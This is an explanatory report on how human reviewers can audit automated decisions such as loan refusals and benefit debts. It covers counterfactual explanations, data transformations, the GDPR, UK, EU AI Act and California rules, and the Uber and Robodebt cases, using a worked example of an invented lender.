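# Counterfactual explanations and what human reviewers need to know to audit automated decisions

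## How automated decisions are made and reviewed

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that a person makes mainly by following software. Banks automate decisions about loans, public agencies about benefits, and employers about which applicants to interview. The organisation that uses the system, called the deploying organisation, is responsible for the result. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that fixed rules and ordinary program logic can automate a decision without artificial intelligence.

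A person refused by an automated system can often ask for a human reviewer, who can change the decision. To judge the decision well, the reviewer has to find out which data the software used, how it turned them into a result, whether the data were accurate, and whether the system worked as its operator claims. One way to test a system is to change an input, run the system again and see whether the outcome changes. This test can help explain a refusal, but it rarely settles whether the refusal was correct.

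### From records to a refusal

Most of these decisions follow similar steps. The organisation starts with raw records, such as payslips, bank transactions and credit bureau entries. Software turns the records into features, the values the model receives, such as monthly income. Any step in this conversion, such as averaging, grouping or filling a gap, is a transformation. The model combines the features into a score, and the system compares the score with a threshold, the point at which the outcome changes from refusal to approval. The organisation then acts on the outcome and sends the person a notice.

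An invented lender makes this concrete. Its model is a single line:

Score = 300 + 0.05 × monthly income in euros − 2 × debt ratio in per cent − 40 × missed payments + 0.5 × months at address

The debt ratio is the share of monthly income spent on debt repayments. The lender counts at most 60 months at the current address and approves a loan at 320 points or more. The applicant has an income of 2,400 euros, a debt ratio of 35 per cent, two missed payments and 24 months at the current address. The score is therefore 300 + 120 − 70 − 80 + 12 = 282. This is 38 points short, so the lender refuses the loan.

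The formula is kept simple so that anyone can work through it with a pencil. Some real scores are almost as simple. The German credit bureau SCHUFA now has a score from 100 to 999 that consumers can calculate by adding up the points for twelve criteria. The points do not rise in a straight line. Under the criterion that SCHUFA describes in *Age of the current address*, a person gets no points for the first seven months at an address, then six points, then more in yearly steps up to 63 in the tenth year, 75 at 15 years and 94 at 20 years. Someone who has lived at an address for one year and 30 days still gets six points, and moves up to the next band the following day.

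Other models are much harder to read. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What is ADM?* (2026), that a credit score may come from decision trees, which sort people through a series of branching conditions. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from three inputs, and even that had 941 weights. In such a model, the effect of an extra 100 euros of income can depend on everything else in the person's file.

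### Where the chain can break

A British benefits case shows problems at several stages of the process at once. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to UK residents who are responsible for a child. To find claimants who had moved abroad, it had the Home Office match airline data against HMRC's claimant records and flag people who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, investigated what followed and published its findings in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HMRC staff handled the enquiries, so the process was not fully automated, but it led from record to letter in much the same way as the lender's.

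The trouble began with the airline data, which record the intention to travel, so a family that cancelled a trip could look like one that had left. The data also missed people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic and across the land border. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee that HMRC had opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland and confirmed 744 of them, or 90%, as eligible. A reviewer who did not know where the data came from could not have found this gap by reading a flagged file. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, says reviewers should know how the organisation collected the inputs and what context it left out.

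Correct records can still yield a wrong or surprising feature. One of SCHUFA's criteria is the number of inquiries and transactions for current accounts and credit cards in the past year, and several within 28 days count as one. Three card applications in the same fortnight therefore count as one inquiry, but three spread over a spring count as three, which is enough to reduce the points for that criterion to the minimum. That rule is deliberate, whereas coding mistakes at the same step are harder to spot because a wrong score can look ordinary on its own. The US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB (2025), found that a coding error had caused the credit bureau Equifax to send lenders inaccurate credit scores and credit attributes. According to American Banker's *CFPB orders Equifax to pay $15 million for credit reporting errors*, more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too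 low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low.

A model can also be wrong about a person even when its input features and calculations are correct. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan patient because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. The patient has thalassaemia, a blood condition that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern does not apply. Sometimes a model predicts the wrong quantity for everyone. Huang and Grote cite the use of health costs as a proxy for health needs, which can differ from costs.

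Someone in the organisation chose the threshold, and it may be stricter than its purpose requires or left over from an older version of the model. The threshold also determines whether an earlier mistake changes the decision. If a fault took 25 points off every score at the invented lender, an applicant with a true score of 400 would still get the loan, but one with a true score of 330 would be refused.

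Then the organisation acts on the result. In its 2024 pilot, HMRC staff first searched the payroll tax system for signs that a flagged claimant was still working in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost money. For the 2025 rollout, HMRC had to rely on temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, but still suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. Marks reported that by 27 July 2026 HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases and found about 14,400 claimants (61%) eligible and 9,300 (39%) ineligible. It is unclear how much the delayed check contributed to the share of eligible claimants. The National Audit Office estimated that the share of ineligible claimants fell from 54% of investigated matches in the pilot to 38% in the rollout, and HMRC attributes the drop to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility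 by telephone.

The last step is the notice, and a bad one can leave an entitled person unable to get a wrong decision corrected. HMRC sent claimants who had travelled to the European Economic Area a 14-page letter with more than 70 standard questions, and those who had travelled elsewhere a six-page letter. A notice can also be too short to be helpful. In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO suggests that someone refused a loan might need to know which data the lender processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified.

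### Before a decision, after it, and across many

The law treats human checks on automated decisions differently depending on when they happen. Human involvement is a person's part in making a decision before it takes effect. At the invented lender, a loan officer would read the file and could still approve the loan before the refusal goes out. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft on the UK's general data protection law, the ICO wants this to happen for every decision, since spot checks leave some cases with no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count. In the ICO's examples, a manager who reviews clocking-in records before warning an employee about lateness is meaningfully involved, but there is no meaningful involvement when a bank's software sets a customer's credit limit in real time.

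Human involvement can be nominal even when a person signs off on each case. The EDPS argues that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. Workload alone can cause this. The AEPD gives the example of a person who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day, which means reading about 21 pages a minute.

Human intervention is a person's review of an automated decision after the affected person asks for it. For example, a refused applicant writes to the lender, and a reviewer with the power to change the result opens the file. The ICO expects this reviewer to see the original facts as well as the data the system used, and to consider any new evidence the applicant sends. Spot checks don't count as human intervention either, because the applicant did not ask for them.

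An audit looks at many decisions together. The EDPS, in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), suggests sampling a fixed share of the decision logs, for example 10%, and making sure the sample includes both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. The favourable ones matter because people seldom complain about them. Nieberg (2026), in *A VA system paid out millions in ‘improper’ claims*, reports that a rules-based tool at the US Department of Veterans Affairs wrongly approved at least $2.7 million in survivor benefits within a year, errors that the department's inspector general found. Reviewing decisions only on request would probably have missed them.

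Reviewing complaints one at a time can also hide a fault that affects thousands. New Zealand officials received warnings over three months but treated them as individual concerns and missed the pattern behind more than 30,000 wrongly suspended payments, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m*. Bias is also hard to spot in individual cases, and Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to uncover it better than explanations of single decisions. The ICO asks organisations to track the outcomes of reviews because frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system. The EDPS says that a system that needs frequent human correction to avoid harm should not be in production.

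Individual review is still needed after an audit confirms a model's overall accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time is wrong about one person in twenty, and confirming that rate does not correct those decisions.

### Counterfactual tests and what they answer

A counterfactual test changes one or more inputs, runs the system again and checks whether the outcome changes. Suppose the reviewer of the loan enters one missed payment instead of two and leaves the other inputs unchanged. The score becomes 322 and the lender's system approves the loan. A counterfactual explanation states such a result as a change to the inputs that would have produced a different outcome: "With one missed payment instead of two, you would have received the loan." Wachter and colleagues, who proposed these explanations for automated decisions, define them as statements that the system returned one score when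 certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another score if those values had been different. Their example is an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have been offered one on £45,000.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the outcome of an automated decision. That depends on how the software works, so a reviewer with access to the version that made the decision can work it out without knowing anything about the applicant's life.

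A counterfactual explanation doesn't show whether the outcome was right. The refusal follows from the lender's rule if the second missed payment happened, but if it didn't, the rule would have approved the applicant. The explanation is the same in both cases, so a reviewer needs the payment history to distinguish them. Huang and Grote make a similar point with a mortgage applicant whom a bank rejects because its records give the wrong debt-to-income ratio. She could discover the mistake from a counterfactual, but only if the bank happened to choose one that mentioned the ratio. Asking her to confirm the figures on file is simpler and more reliable. Counterfactuals are more useful when the complaint is about the rule itself. If changing only an applicant's race would have turned a refusal into an offer, Huang and Grote regard that as grounds to demand that the organisation revoke the decision.

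The applicant may care most about what to do now. Recourse means the steps a person can take to get a better outcome, and finding them requires more than a list of changed inputs. The thesis *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) uses a refused home-renovation loan to distinguish explaining an outcome from recommending actions. In the invented case, if both missed payments are real, the applicant cannot go back and make one of them on time. Staying put raises the score by half a point a month, but the 60-month cap limits the gain to 18 points. With everything else unchanged, the score would stop at 300 and the lender would still refuse.

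## What the law expects a reviewer to know

The invented lender's refusal clearly falls under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The article restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have a legal effect on a person or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea of such a restriction to a 1978 French law that barred courts from judging a person's behaviour solely by automated processing.

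Article 22 of the GDPR entitles some people to a human reviewer but does not specify what the reviewer must know. Most of the detail comes from regulators' guidance, which courts need not follow. The EU's AI Act and California's privacy rules write some of this detail into law, but as of December 2026 neither set of duties applies yet.

### Article 22 and token reviewers

Article 22 of the GDPR allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the automation must provide suitable safeguards, but the GDPR does not specify them, as Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) point out in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA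 governance of automated and algorithmic systems*. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, face tighter limits.

If the lender qualifies for the contract exception, it may refuse automatically and provide a reviewer when the applicant asks for one. If it qualifies for no exception, a loan officer has to take part before the refusal takes effect, and a review weeks later would not make the original decision lawful. This assumes that Article 22 is a ban, which applies whether or not anyone complains. A few scholars read its wording, a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, as a right to object, but the EU's data protection authorities have treated it as a ban since issuing guidelines on it in 2017.

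The same guidelines cover organisations that add a person to the process for show. Their main rule is that oversight has to be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture", as quoted in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP). Under the guidelines, the person should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Even a senior loan officer would fall short by seeing only "282, refuse" and clicking to confirm, without considering the other relevant data. The AP adds that if reviewers have no room to decide whether other facts matter, the decision could still count as solely automated.

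In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to companies that only calculate a score. A lender had refused an applicant after getting negative information from the credit bureau SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the bureau how it had worked out the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation from either company, because the lender often doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score and the bureau could say that it had decided nothing. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a ban in principle, which applies even if the person affected doesn't invoke it.

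The judgment affects which organization needs a competent reviewer. Suppose the invented lender had bought the score of 282 from a bureau and refused everyone below 320. Its own reviewer could question the threshold or approve the loan anyway, but could not see that the two missed payments had lowered the applicant's score by 80 points, or correct the payment record. Someone at the bureau would have to do that. The judgment's effect is less clear when a lender weighs the score against bank statements and an interview, because "draws strongly" leaves room for argument about how much weight is too much.

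Article 22 nearly changed in 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed new wording that would change the contract exception, as part of the digital omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, argued that the change would tie necessity to how a company designs its service, so automation could become lawful simply because the business model depended on it. Domínguez de Olazábal works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups that opposed much of the package.

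EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, dropped the new wording from its first compromise text. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) summarises that position, covering pseudonymised data, cookies and breach reports, and lists no change to Article 22. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin only when the Parliament has its own position. The existing text therefore remains in force, though the Parliament could still seek changes to it.

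### The UK's new articles and the ICO's criteria

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The new articles are not retroactive, so someone reviewing a refusal from January 2026 has to apply the old Article 22.

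Under the new rules, a British lender no longer needs a contract, consent or a special law before it lets software refuse a loan, but it must provide the safeguards in Article 22C. This article, in the UK GDPR chapter *Rights of the data subject*, requires the organisation to give the person information about the decision and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data. Organisations also may not automate a significant decision on the basis of "recognised legitimate interests", which are purposes that the law approves in advance as being in the public interest.

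Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", but leaves "meaningful" largely undefined. It only requires anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations that declare particular kinds of involvement meaningful or not, if Parliament approves, so the binding test could change without a new Act.

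The draft guidance from the ICO fills in the definition. A person is meaningfully involved if they:

- assess the decision at a point when they can still affect the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The ICO also wants a record of what the reviewer did. It warns that profiling can be too complex for reviewers to explain or challenge, so a lender that relies heavily on profiling will find it harder to show that its loan officers do more than agree with the automated decision.

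The ICO expects nearly the same of a reviewer who takes up the case after a complaint, but its list of what the reviewer must understand leaves out the system's logic. The ICO may not have intended this omission, since in the same draft it tells organisations to understand the underlying rules well enough to explain them. The omission would matter in practice, because a reviewer who knew only that 282 is below 320 could not tell that a single wrongly recorded missed payment had decided the case. The reviewer would also need to know that each missed payment subtracts 40 points.

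The lender's reviewer should see the original facts, including the payslips behind the income figure of 2,400 euros. A reviewer with only the figure can repeat the calculation but cannot discover that someone left out a month's overtime. The organisation has one month to act on the request, and can take two more months if the case is complex.

Some automatic results fall outside these rules. The ICO's example is a shop that decides in advance which payment cards to accept, so the software only applies a choice that a human has already made. A lettings platform that uses payment history and landlords' ratings to determine whether someone may rent an expensive property is making a decision, because it evaluates the person. The invented lender's formula is as fixed as a list of payment cards, but it is much closer to the lettings platform because it uses income and missed payments to judge an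 applicant. If an organisation cannot reliably tell which of its decisions will affect people significantly, the ICO wants it to apply the safeguards to all of them.

These criteria are still a draft. The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* gave that summer as the expected date for the final version. The regulator's schedule, ICO's *Technology*, gives "Winter 2026", and on 13 November 2026 ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. By then the Information Commission had taken over the ICO's functions. It must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which is unlikely to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take that code into account, which they need not do with ordinary guidance.

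### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR protects people whose data organisations use. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems, and its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as assessing creditworthiness, eligibility for public benefits or job applications.

Article 14 requires the company that builds the system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system.

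Under Article 26, the deploying organisation must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs.

Article 14 mostly describes knowledge of the system as a whole. Someone with that knowledge might notice that this month's scores are 25 points lower than last month's, which a reviewer with one applicant's file would never see. They could still have no idea whether a particular applicant missed a payment. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 lets a refused applicant demand a review, so they supplement Article 22 and cannot replace it. Some systems that Article 22 covers also fall outside the AI Act, because the Act does not cover software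 that only carries out rules written entirely by people. If the invented lender's staff chose the points in its formula by hand, Articles 14 and 26 would probably not apply to it.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The technical standards for companies to follow were not ready, and EU legislators agreed on 7 May 2026 to postpone the duties. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that affect fundamental rights, including those for credit, benefits and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Parliament adopted the change on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*.

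### California's test and the Dutch questions

California's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, must analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Rijo reports that the state approved the rules on 23 September 2025 and that the duties on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027.

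California's rule is close to the European guidelines, but it makes the reviewer's knowledge part of the law. It also requires less knowledge than the British draft. A loan officer who understands that a score of 282 is 38 points short, reads the rest of the file and is free to approve the loan would pass California's test without knowing how the formula produces the score. The ICO would expect the officer to understand the logic as well. California uses similar standards for reviews after the decision. A business can often avoid offering people an opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the result.

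The AP instead asks organisations a long series of questions, grouped under the human, technology and design, process, and governance. It presents them as an aid to thinking, not a checklist. Many concern facts that a system handles badly. An algorithm might treat a very high amount as a sign of fraud when someone has misplaced a comma, or draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person's address is protected. A warehouse system might flag an employee for clocking in late on the day of a dentist's appointment. The AP therefore asks whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm, and whether they can disregard, supplement or correct its data.

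The AP does not assume that more human judgment is always better. Reviewers bring their own biases, and asking for more information can burden the person concerned. Reviewers can also find it hard to defend their judgment against an algorithm's score. In one of the AP's examples, an interviewer doubts a candidate's leadership but hesitates because an algorithm has given the candidate's cover letter a 9. In another, an intermediary handling insurance claims instructs both the algorithm's designers and the reviewers not to favour policyholders too often. That instruction would undermine the review even if the reviewers had all the data and training they needed.

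The document mainly covers human involvement before a decision, but the AP considers its points relevant to reviews on request too. The AP expects meaningful involvement to be easier to organise for systems that follow written rules than for machine learning, where a computer works out the link between input and output.

### The Uber fine

The AP has since applied Article 22 in one of the largest cases under the GDPR. On 21 August 2026 it announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber over its drivers' accounts. The case, which concerned events between 2018 and 2022, began with complaints from 171 drivers in France and reached the Dutch regulator because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

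Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers lost their income from Uber while locked out. The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had broken the ban on solely automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about these decisions. It also said that Uber had since stopped the violations.

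Uber disputes the findings and the size of the fine. In a Reuters report carried by CNA, the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also said that drivers could challenge a suspension, and that in 2021 it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings.

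Part of the dispute is whether people at Uber reviewed the permanent deactivations, and records of who looked at what should help to settle that. For the temporary suspensions, the harder issue is whether a short loss of access to work is serious enough to fall under Article 22. The AP thinks it is. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that drivers lost all their income "from one moment to the next". A chance to complain afterwards is a weak answer to this, because under Article 22 a later review is enough only if one of the exceptions allows the automated decision in the first place. The figure of 126 drivers is relevant to whether the fine is proportionate, but it covers one year and leaves out the temporary suspensions.

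Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The EU's Platform Work Directive, a newer law, also covers this kind of work. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*, notes that the directive has its own rules on human oversight and review. Under these rules, a human must make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account.

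### An individual right or an organisation's duty

Article 22 treats human intervention as something a person can demand. Lazcoz and de Hert think this is the wrong approach, because an individual right can put a human into the process but does little to show whether that human influences the decision. A rejected loan applicant, for example, has no right to learn which officer looked at the file before the refusal, or to contact that officer. Article 22's predecessor in the EU's 1995 data protection directive was rarely enforced and easy to get around, and Lazcoz and de Hert call Article 22 itself an "unenforceable second-class right".

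They would treat human intervention as part of accountability, the GDPR principle that an organisation must comply with the rules and be able to demonstrate it. The organisation would then do much of the work before anyone complains. It would plan the reviews in its data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of personal data. For as long as it used the system, it would collect evidence that the reviews were meaningful.

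The case for the individual right is that it brings in facts the organisation lacks. If one of the two missed payments belongs to another customer with the same name, the applicant is most likely to notice, and no impact assessment would reveal it. Lazcoz and de Hert accept that this matters. In the preparatory documents for the 1995 directive, they found two reasons for requiring a human: to let people contest decisions and to keep organisations responsible for them. They consider responsibility more important. A sceptic could reply that an organisation that writes its own assessment has a strong incentive to conclude that its reviewers are doing well.

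Their conclusion that the right is unenforceable looks much weaker now, since it predates both the SCHUFA judgment and the Uber fine. The Uber case began with individual complaints, but they led to a finding only after a regulator investigated the company's practices. Ponce Del Castillo describes a similar dependence in the debate on the digital omnibus, arguing that workers will find violations harder to prove if organisations no longer have to document what they do. Lazcoz and de Hert have the stronger argument on the narrower question of what a reviewer knows, because an applicant can demand a reviewer, but only the organisation can train one, open the records to them and give them the power to change the result.

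The table below sets out what each regime requires of the reviewer and whether it is binding.

| Source | What the reviewer must understand | What the reviewer must see | What the reviewer must be able to do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not specified | Not specified | Take part before the decision or, where the contract or consent exception applies, review it on request | Binding |
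| SCHUFA judgment | Not specified | Not specified | As under Article 22, but at the company that calculates the score if the lender draws strongly on it | Binding |
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Enough to be competent to change the decision | All relevant data | Change the decision | Guidance |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Not specified | Not specified | Be meaningfully involved before the decision, or intervene on request | Binding since 5 February 2026 |
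| ICO criteria | Outputs, limitations and risks; also the logic, if involved before the decision | Relevant data; in a review on request, also the original facts and the person's new evidence | Change the decision | Draft guidance |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system's capacities and limitations, its output and the risk of automation bias | The system's operation, including anomalies | Disregard or reverse an output and stop the system | Binding text; applies from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
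| California's rules | How to interpret and use the output | The output and any other relevant information | Make or change the decision | Binding text; applies from 1 January 2027 |
| AP questions | What the algorithm leaves out or oversimplifies | All relevant factors, if necessary beyond the algorithm's data | Disregard, supplement or correct the data and depart from the output | Guidance, from a consultation document |

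## Reconstructing how the input data were transformed

The refused applicant's file lists her income as 2,400 euros a month, which has never been her monthly pay. Her employer's annual statement correctly shows 28,800 euros, and the lender's software divided that by twelve. But she started the job in April, so she earned that amount in nine months, at 3,200 euros a month, which is still her pay.

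The mistake affects the score twice. Her debt payments of 840 euros are 35 per cent of 2,400 but 26.25 per cent of 3,200. With her actual pay, the score is 300 + 160 − 52.5 − 80 + 12 = 339.5, and the lender approves the loan. Of the 57.5 extra points, 40 come from the income itself and 17.5 from the debt ratio.

The lender could argue that a twelve-month average is reasonable because three months without pay are a sign of risk. To judge that argument, the reviewer needs the written definition of the feature. If the definition is "current monthly pay", the software calculated it wrongly. If it is "average over the past year", the software worked as designed and the applicant's complaint is about the design. Even then, the lender would have to explain why it compares this month's debt payments with average income over the past twelve months.

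### Other transformations that change the outcome

Averaging is one of several routine steps that can lead to a refusal even when the records are correct. Each example below starts from the corrected score of 339.5 and changes one step.

Grouping replaces an exact value with a band. Suppose the lender sorts incomes into bands 1,000 euros wide and counts everyone in a band as earning its lowest amount. An income of 3,200 euros falls in the band from 2,500 to 3,499, so it counts as 2,500. The score drops to 304.5, even if the lender still uses the exact income to calculate the debt ratio. If the lender had used the middle of the band, about 3,000 euros, the score would have been 329.5 and she would have got the loan.

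Many models need a number in every field, so software has to fill in missing values. If the applicant's bank sends her repayment details a day late, the software might use the average debt ratio of other applicants, say 40 per cent, which gives a score of 312. A reviewer will probably miss the estimate unless the system marks it, because it looks the same as a measured value.

Encoding turns words into numbers. Suppose the payment history lists two missed payments and one "payment holiday", a month when the bank had agreed she did not have to pay. The lender's software has only two codes, 0 for paid and 1 for missed, and assigns a 1 to anything other than "paid". The software therefore records three missed payments, and her score is 299.5.

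Software also links records from different sources. Her bank and a credit bureau might both list a loan she repays at 400 euros a month, but spell the finance company's name differently. If the software fails to match the names, it counts the loan twice. Her recorded debt payments then rise from 840 to 1,240 euros, or 38.75 per cent of her income, and the score falls to 314.5.

The hardest step to check is adding a score bought from another firm. Suppose the lender buys a rating from a bureau that can add or subtract up to 50 points. The bureau subtracts 30 for the two missed payments, for which the lender has already subtracted 80. The result is 309.5, another refusal. Each company has followed its own formula correctly, and a reviewer could find the double counting only by seeing both formulas.

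### How Robodebt averaged people's incomes

Australia's government made the averaging mistake on a national scale. From about July 2015 to November 2019, its Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people who seemed to have under-reported their earnings. According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the software spread a person's income from tax office records evenly over the fortnights under review, then compared each assumed amount with the income the person had reported for that fortnight.

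The law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a recipient earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her annual income assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. The government asks her to repay benefits even though her employer's total and her own reports are correct. The same arithmetic that overstates her income while she was on benefits understated the loan applicant's income in the months that mattered.

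Students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the public inquiry into the scheme. That inquiry, a Royal Commission that could compel witnesses, published its report in July 2023. Employers did not have to state the period of work more precisely than the financial year, according to the report's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). The software often averaged income over the whole year even when someone had worked for only part of it.

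Some recipients logged on, saw their employer's name and their total earnings for the year, and confirmed both because both were correct. The department then averaged the total across fortnights and raised a debt, without warning them that it would use their answer this way. Huang and Grote suggest asking people to confirm the figures on file, but that would not have helped here, because the department asked about the annual total and calculated the debt from fortnightly amounts.

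The software made other errors when transforming the data. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count the same earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name across two sets of records.

### What staff could check

Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not explain the difference, required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. Officers sometimes used averages, but often only after the recipient had agreed that the average matched what they had earned. An official gave similar evidence to the royal commission, saying that the department had used averaging before but had checked more with employers before sending notices (The New Daily, *Robodebt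 rushed, royal commission hears*, 2023).

From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week. It treated the tax office figure as correct unless the recipient disproved it, and did not require the employer to confirm it. The letters left out the compliance division's telephone number, and officers had instructions to direct people to the website. Reviews went back about five years, although the department's website had told recipients to keep payslips for six months. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients had contacted the department, so it could have expected to average the incomes of most of the others.

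Staff could still calculate a person's real income if that person sent in payslips or bank statements. In the class action that followed, the Federal Court of Australia found that the department had assessed the debts of about 202,000 people from such evidence rather than from averages. If the person did not reply, the procedure let the debt go ahead without evidence of fortnightly pay. More human involvement alone would not have fixed this. In a manual version of the scheme that the department ran in 2015, staff also relied on the annual tax data when a recipient did not respond.

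Some employees saw the problem, and Colleen Taylor, a front-line officer, raised it within the department in 2017, saying that "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers", according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*. Senior officials seem to have regarded the recipient's reply as the safeguard. InQueensland's *Robodebt bureaucrats ‘not troubled’ by accuracy doubts raised over welfare debts* (2022) reports that counsel asked Kathryn Campbell, the department's former head, whether she was troubled that averaging would create debts that did not exist. She replied that she was troubled that citizens "weren’t able to engage with the system".

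### How many debts, and why nobody stopped them

Based on figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), the government carried out about 1.15 million reviews under the three main automated versions of the scheme. More than 80% of these came after the start of 2017, when newspapers were already widely reporting wrong debts. Not every review led to a debt. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest settlement, put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them.

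In 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and wrongly stated that the way income was assessed would stay the same.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, examined the scheme in 2017 and concluded that its business rules accurately captured the legal requirements and that the debts it raised were accurate given the information available. Officials had at first given him only a new legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort. When he asked for earlier advice, they gave him the 2014 opinion with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found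 that one official had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman, and another by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission.

Individual appeals did not stop the scheme either. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, repeatedly cancelled debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected those cases but kept using averages in others. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn of them.

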